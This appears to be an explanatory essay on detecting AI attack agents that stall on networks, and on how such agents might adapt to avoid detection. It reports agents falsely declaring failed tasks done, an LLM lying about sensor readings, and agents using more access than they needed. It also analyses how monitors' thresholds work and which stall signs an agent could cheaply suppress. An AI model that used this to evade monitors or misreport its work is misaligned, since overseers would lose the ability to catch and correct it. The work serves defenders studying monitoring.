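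An operator can reduce this cost by using the expensive check only on runs flagged as stalled. If a check adds 11% to the cost of a run and the operator applies it to 12% of runs, it adds about 1.3% overall, or somewhat more because stalled runs tend to be long. Wei and colleagues found a similar advantage on web tasks, where checks triggered by events cost less per task than checks at fixed intervals ($0.21 instead of $0.24) and gave a higher success rate (58.8% instead of 52.5%).

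### Agents that never stall

The most serious objection is that a dangerous agent may be making good progress. Once the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face had working credentials, a stall detector monitoring only that attack might have flagged little. Wei and colleagues describe a milder version, "silent semantic drift", in which every step looks reasonable but the agent has already moved away from what the user wanted. A sizeable share of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task done.

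Broader monitors catch some of what stall detectors miss. Dubey tested the monitor, which looks for unusual behaviour in general, on agent runs that other researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. It flagged 31% of the unsafe runs, including about half of those in which an agent used more access than it needed, but only 4% of those involving inaccurate information. These figures don't measure how often unsafe agents stall, because the monitor also flags other unusual behaviour.

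When misbehaviour is rare, random checks of the unflagged runs would find few of the misbehaving agents that the stall flag misses. In the invented example, the flag misses 40 such agents among about 880,000 unflagged runs, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain, on average, fewer than one. To find the rest, the operator needs alarms that detect the harmful actions themselves, such as using another person's credentials or contacting an outside system, whether or not the agent is stuck.

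## What happens when agents adapt?

An attacker who knows that defenders look for loops and repeated failures has a reason to change the agent. The attacker could tell the agent to act less conspicuously, penalise it during training whenever a defender detects it, or use a more capable model. A more capable model may loop less even if nobody intends it to hide. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because an agent that ignores an instruction might still learn from a penalty.

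### Telling an agent to be quiet

The clearest test of an instruction involves robots instead of computer networks. In *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, Anand and Pappas (2026) simulated a team of four robots surveying a 36-cell grid. Each robot measures cells and shares its readings with its neighbours to build a common map. One robot is an adversary that tries to make the map as wrong as possible by reporting false readings. The others can catch it by measuring a cell again, but each robot can take only 14 measurements, so every check leaves one fewer for new cells.

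Two detectors compare the readings. The first raises an alarm if two readings of the same cell differ by more than a threshold. The second keeps a running score for each neighbour, to catch lies too small for the first. After each check, the score becomes

S_new = max(0, S + |r| − κ)

Here r is the difference between the two readings and κ is an allowance for ordinary error. In units of the sensor's typical error, the first detector's threshold was 2.77, κ was 1.69, and the second detector raised an alarm at a score of about 1.6. If a neighbour's readings are wrong by 2.6 units twice in a row, the first detector raises no alarm, but the running score rises to 0.91 and then 1.82, which triggers the second detector.

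In one version, the adversary was a language model, Qwen3-8B. Its instructions included the threshold, a warning about the cumulative test and a budget of 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 alarms. Each round, they also included the number of alarms it had caused so far.

The model caused 10 to 12 more alarms per run than an honest robot would, whatever its alarm budget. It falsified about 12 readings per run, nearly all with values at one end of the possible range. The other robots checked roughly 70–80% of its readings, so a budget of one alarm would have allowed only one or two such false readings.

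An algorithm that Anand and Pappas designed for the purpose did similar damage with far fewer extra alarms than the language model. With budgets of 0.5 and 1, it added total errors of 59 and 65 to a map whose cells range from 0 to 100, and caused at most 1.4 extra alarms. The language model added between 48 and 118, with no clear relation to its budget. The algorithm also exceeded its budget. With a budget of 2, it caused 3.8 extra alarms, partly because two robots sometimes checked the same lie and each raised an alarm.

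The language model had more help than an intruder on a network usually gets, since nobody tells an intruder how many alerts it has set off. It still didn't limit its lies, which is a good reason to doubt that an agent will be quiet just because its prompt sets a limit. But the model was small, and it was lying rather than stuck, so the experiment doesn't show that a stuck agent would keep looping after an instruction to stop. The algorithm's results also suggest that restraint is easier to build into software than to request in a prompt, so a defender shouldn't rely on agents being as unrestrained as this model.

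Penetration tests give some evidence that telling agents to be careful doesn't reliably work. The attackers on the monitored practice networks were noisy despite instructions to work slowly and avoid repeating failed commands. Dawson and Wood say that agents in real security work made careless mistakes even when explicitly told not to. In one StealthBench run, an agent described a non-destructive approach and then didn't follow it. However, none of the benchmark's own prompts asked for stealth, so its results can't show how much such an instruction would help.

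### Training an agent to avoid detection

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding some outcomes and penalising others. Most of the evidence on penalties for being detected comes from small programs trained this way in simulated networks, not from language models. These programs choose from a short list of actions, such as scanning a machine or exploiting a service, and can practise an attack thousands of times.

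The experiment in *Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant to stalls because its simulated defender looks for repeated actions. The attacker has to find some data and send it out of the network. It loses 1 point for every step, gains 100 for success, and loses 50 if it is detected, which ends the attack. An attack that succeeds after 20 steps scores 80, while one detected after 20 steps scores −70.

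The table gives results for the larger of their two networks, with a limit of 60 steps.

| Attacker | Won, no defender | Won, with defender | Detected by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 19% | 2% | 94% |
| Random actions without repeats | 41% | 10% | 84% |
| Trained attacker | 59% | 71% | 25% |
| GPT-4, with no training for the task | 100% | 50% | 43% |

The defender detected the trained attacker much less often than it detected GPT-4, whose prompt didn't tell it to avoid the defender. The GPT-4 figures come from only 30 attacks. The trained attacker also won more often with a defender present than without one. Rigaki and colleagues think the detections helped the attacker learn. If so, it may have learned from the penalty for being detected to drop actions that were wasting its time anyway.

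Avoiding repeats made much less difference on its own, reducing detection from 94% to 84%. The defender has a separate threshold for each type of action, so an agent that scans one machine after another can probably still exceed the threshold for scanning.

In *DYNAS*, Hassan, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against a defender that builds up suspicion about each machine and can then isolate it, patch it or monitor it more closely. The attacker can see exactly how close each machine is to triggering a response, which a real intruder rarely could. Hassan and colleagues tested four attacker designs on four simulated networks, with a limit of 400 steps per attack.

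When the defences were active from the start of training, three of the four designs learned almost nothing. They captured between zero and about two important machines per attack and used nearly all their steps, so training under full defences had in effect produced agents that stalled. The fourth design, which chooses a subgoal and keeps to it for several steps, captured between 9 and 30 machines but also used all 400 steps.

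The results were very different when training began without defences and added them in stages. The three weaker designs then captured 9 to 30 machines in 117 to 255 steps. Attackers in this simulation can end their own runs, so they may have become faster partly by learning when to stop. An attacker that stops earlier gives a defender less time to notice that it is stuck.

Defences still seem to have slowed the attackers and limited how many machines they captured. On a network of 86 machines, attackers trained and tested without defences captured 32 to 37 machines in 81 to 113 steps. With defences and staged training, they captured 17 to 20 in 200 to 238 steps. The reward per captured machine was roughly five to ten times higher in the defended runs, depending on the design. This suggests that other settings changed too, so the defences may not explain the whole difference.

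The defended runs also had three difficulties besides detection: false scan results, services that temporarily disappeared and actions that timed out. The study measured rewards, steps and captured machines, so it doesn't show how often the defender detected each design.

*Exposing Surveillance Detection Routes via Reinforcement Learning, Attack Graphs, and Cyber Terrain* (2022) varied the penalty itself. A larger penalty made the trained agent explore fewer services and take over one high-penalty machine instead of two. The agent became more cautious but learned less about the network.

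Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, gave attackers a tool that was harder to detect. In their simulated network of 13 machines, the defender normally detects an exploit 95% of the time, but the new tool reduced that rate to 10%. They measured the attacker's success as the share of time steps in which it disrupted a critical server.

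The quiet tool raised trained attackers' success from 0 to about 0.7 against a defender called KEEP, but only from about 0.65 to 0.72 against another defender. Retraining KEEP against one of the new attackers cut that attacker's success to 0.08, but made KEEP slightly worse against older attackers. The new attacker had no chance to retrain in response, so KEEP's advantage might not have lasted.

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide the monitored behaviour instead of dropping it. A stalled agent, for example, might learn to look productive while remaining stuck. Dawson and Wood leave to future work whether agents can learn to fool StealthBench's judges.

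### Getting better without trying to hide

A better model can repeat itself less without being told to or penalised for repetition. On the smaller network used by Rigaki and colleagues, with no defender and a simple prompt, GPT-3.5 never won, mainly because it repeated actions, while GPT-4 won every attack it could finish. Both models are now old, but newer ones still get stuck on harder tasks.

Rigaki and colleagues tried to break the repetition by giving the agent a fuller list of its past actions and making its output more random when it repeated itself. This raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 0% to 27%, but GPT-4's fell from 100% to 43%. An attacker who forces an agent to vary its actions may therefore make a good agent worse.

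*The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes an attacker that seems to have become quieter by accident. During training, it lost a point for every step that didn't earn a reward, but nothing for being detected. On unfamiliar networks, it scored −301 on average, compared with −717 to −797 for attackers that searched in a fixed or random order.

The trained attacker came to prefer exploiting software vulnerabilities to guessing passwords. Exploits were faster and involved fewer steps that a defender could observe. Defenders did much worse against this attacker. The fewer observable steps may be part of the reason, but the defenders had trained only against simpler attackers, and the attacker's speed alone would have made it harder to stop.

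This kind of change is especially awkward for defenders because the attacker gives up nothing by making it. An agent that finds a working route sooner also has fewer failures to conceal.

### Can an agent just act normal?

Security researchers studied attackers who adapt to detectors long before language-model agents existed. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduced the mimicry attack, in which a sophisticated attacker disguises an intrusion to evade the detector. Wagner and Soto used the idea to break a published detection system and worked through an attack on a real implementation.

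Good results against ordinary attacks don't show that a detector, such as a loop counter with a published threshold, will work against someone who has studied it. But an attacker who disguises an exploit can still look abnormal in the steps leading up to it, particularly if there are many of them. An agent that doesn't know how to get in may need many.

The sequential scan test gives a simple way to calculate how hard it is to look normal. In the example described earlier, each failed first contact with a machine multiplies a visitor's suspicion score by 4, and each success divides it by 4. On a logarithmic scale, a failure adds ln 4, or about 1.39, and a success subtracts the same amount. If a visitor succeeds with probability s, the average change per attempt is

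(1 − s) ln 4 − s ln 4 = (1 − 2s) ln 4

This average is called the drift. The last column below assumes that attempts are independent and uses the same thresholds as before.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Average change in log suspicion | Chance of an alarm before the detector clears the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.83 | 99.6% |
| 40% | +0.28 | 84% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | −0.28 | 16% |
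| 80% | −0.83 | 0.4% |

Suspicion stops growing on average once half of a visitor's attempts succeed, but a run of bad luck will still trigger the alarm half the time.

The test measures how little a visitor knows about the network. Only successes and failures count, so an agent can't improve its score by varying its commands or explaining its actions better. It would have to learn which machines exist, or spend effort on contacts that succeed.

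That effort can be considerable. An agent that succeeds in two out of ten attempts would need six more successes to reach a 50% success rate, which means 60% more contacts. Because only first contacts count, each of those successes would have to come from a different machine that the agent already knew about but had not yet contacted. The extra contacts could also show up on other sensors.

A defender can raise the break-even point by tuning the detector for better-informed scanners. If it is set for scanners that succeed 40% of the time instead of 20%, a failure triples the suspicion score and a success halves it. The score then rises, on average, as long as fewer than about 61% of attempts succeed. Detection is slower, however, because catching a scanner that succeeds at the assumed rate takes about twice as many attempts.

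The scan test would miss a stuck agent that knows every machine but lacks a password. On tests based on failed logins, the agent could improve its record only by finding a password that works, making other successful logins, or guessing less.

### What stealth costs

A defender might not mind if an agent hides its stalls, as long as hiding makes the attack slower, more expensive or less likely to succeed. The simulations provide some evidence that it does. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), a fast scan takes one step and has a 75% chance of being detected, while a quiet scan takes three steps and has a 25% chance. The attacker that always scanned quietly was less of a threat because it spent so long scanning before it tried to exploit anything.

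A long stall could also expose an agent, even if each quiet action is fairly unlikely to. If a defender has a 25% chance of noticing each quiet scan and detections are independent, the chance of noticing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

Simulations can exaggerate how much delay hurts an attacker, because a simulated attack usually ends after a fixed number of steps. A real intruder may have weeks, and an agent needs little computation while it waits. Delay matters more if the agent's stolen credentials will soon expire, or if the delay gives the defender time to find the intrusion in some other way.

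Caution can also use up an agent's computing budget. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* describes a 2026 experiment in which the model calls an agent uses to check for decoys come out of the same budget as the attack.

Dawson and Wood calculated that GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.12 for each task it solved, and $2.05 for each task it solved without careless mistakes. Across the models, counting only these clean successes raised the cost per success by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.8. These figures show the cost of repeating a task until a run happens to be clean. An agent that deliberately tried to be careful might cost more or less.

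Some quiet models also solved fewer tasks. Like Trinity, Nemotron 3 Ultra was rarely careless. It made a careless mistake while solving the task in only 7% of its runs, but it solved just 33 of 70. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that being careful caused the lower success rate.

How much an agent gives up to be stealthy depends heavily on the task, and it may give up nothing if the obvious route is already quiet. In one StealthBench task, every run solved the problem cleanly. In another, agents solved the problem in about 70% of runs but never cleanly, because they all used identifiable or persistent infrastructure to receive a response.

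A noisy network can also make stealth easier. *The MAL Simulator* compared perfect alerts with alerts that had a 1% false positive rate and a 1% false negative rate for each attack step. With the noisy alerts, the average loss for a simple rule-based defender rose about tenfold, although the attackers used the same strategies. Each time step produced about three false observations, enough for the defender's immediate responses to cause large losses.

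An agent that adapts to its monitor may eventually be able to stay hidden only by stopping. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) models a game in which the attacker and defender adapt to each other. When the defender is certain that an attack is under way, the attacker can avoid detection only by abandoning the attack, which earns a reward of zero, less than it earns while the defender is unsure.

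### Which signs are cheap to suppress?

How much an agent loses by suppressing a stalling behaviour depends mainly on whether it needs that behaviour. An agent gains nothing by repeating an action that will always fail, so removing the repetition can improve the attack as well as hide it. An agent exploring an unfamiliar network learns from its failures, so it would lose information by avoiding them. The ratings below are judgements based on this reasoning and the evidence above, since nobody has measured all these losses in one experiment.

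| Sign | What the agent gives up by suppressing it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats of a failed action | Usually nothing, unless the fault is temporary | Low |
| High speed | Time | Low without a deadline |
| A noisy tool | Little, if a quieter one works as well | Low once the attacker has it |
| Contact with decoys | Computing budget, and real machines it avoids by mistake | Moderate |
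| Failed contact with unknown machines | Information about the network | High |
| Repeated password guesses | A chance of getting in when it has no other route | High |

Exact loops are the easiest sign of a stall to recognise, but they are also among the easiest to remove. Signs that are harder to remove, such as exploring and guessing, are more likely to survive, but they are less specific to stalls because an intruder that has just arrived also explores and guesses. They indicate that a visitor lacks knowledge or access, whether or not it is stuck. An agent that obtains a working password can also stop guessing without losing anything.
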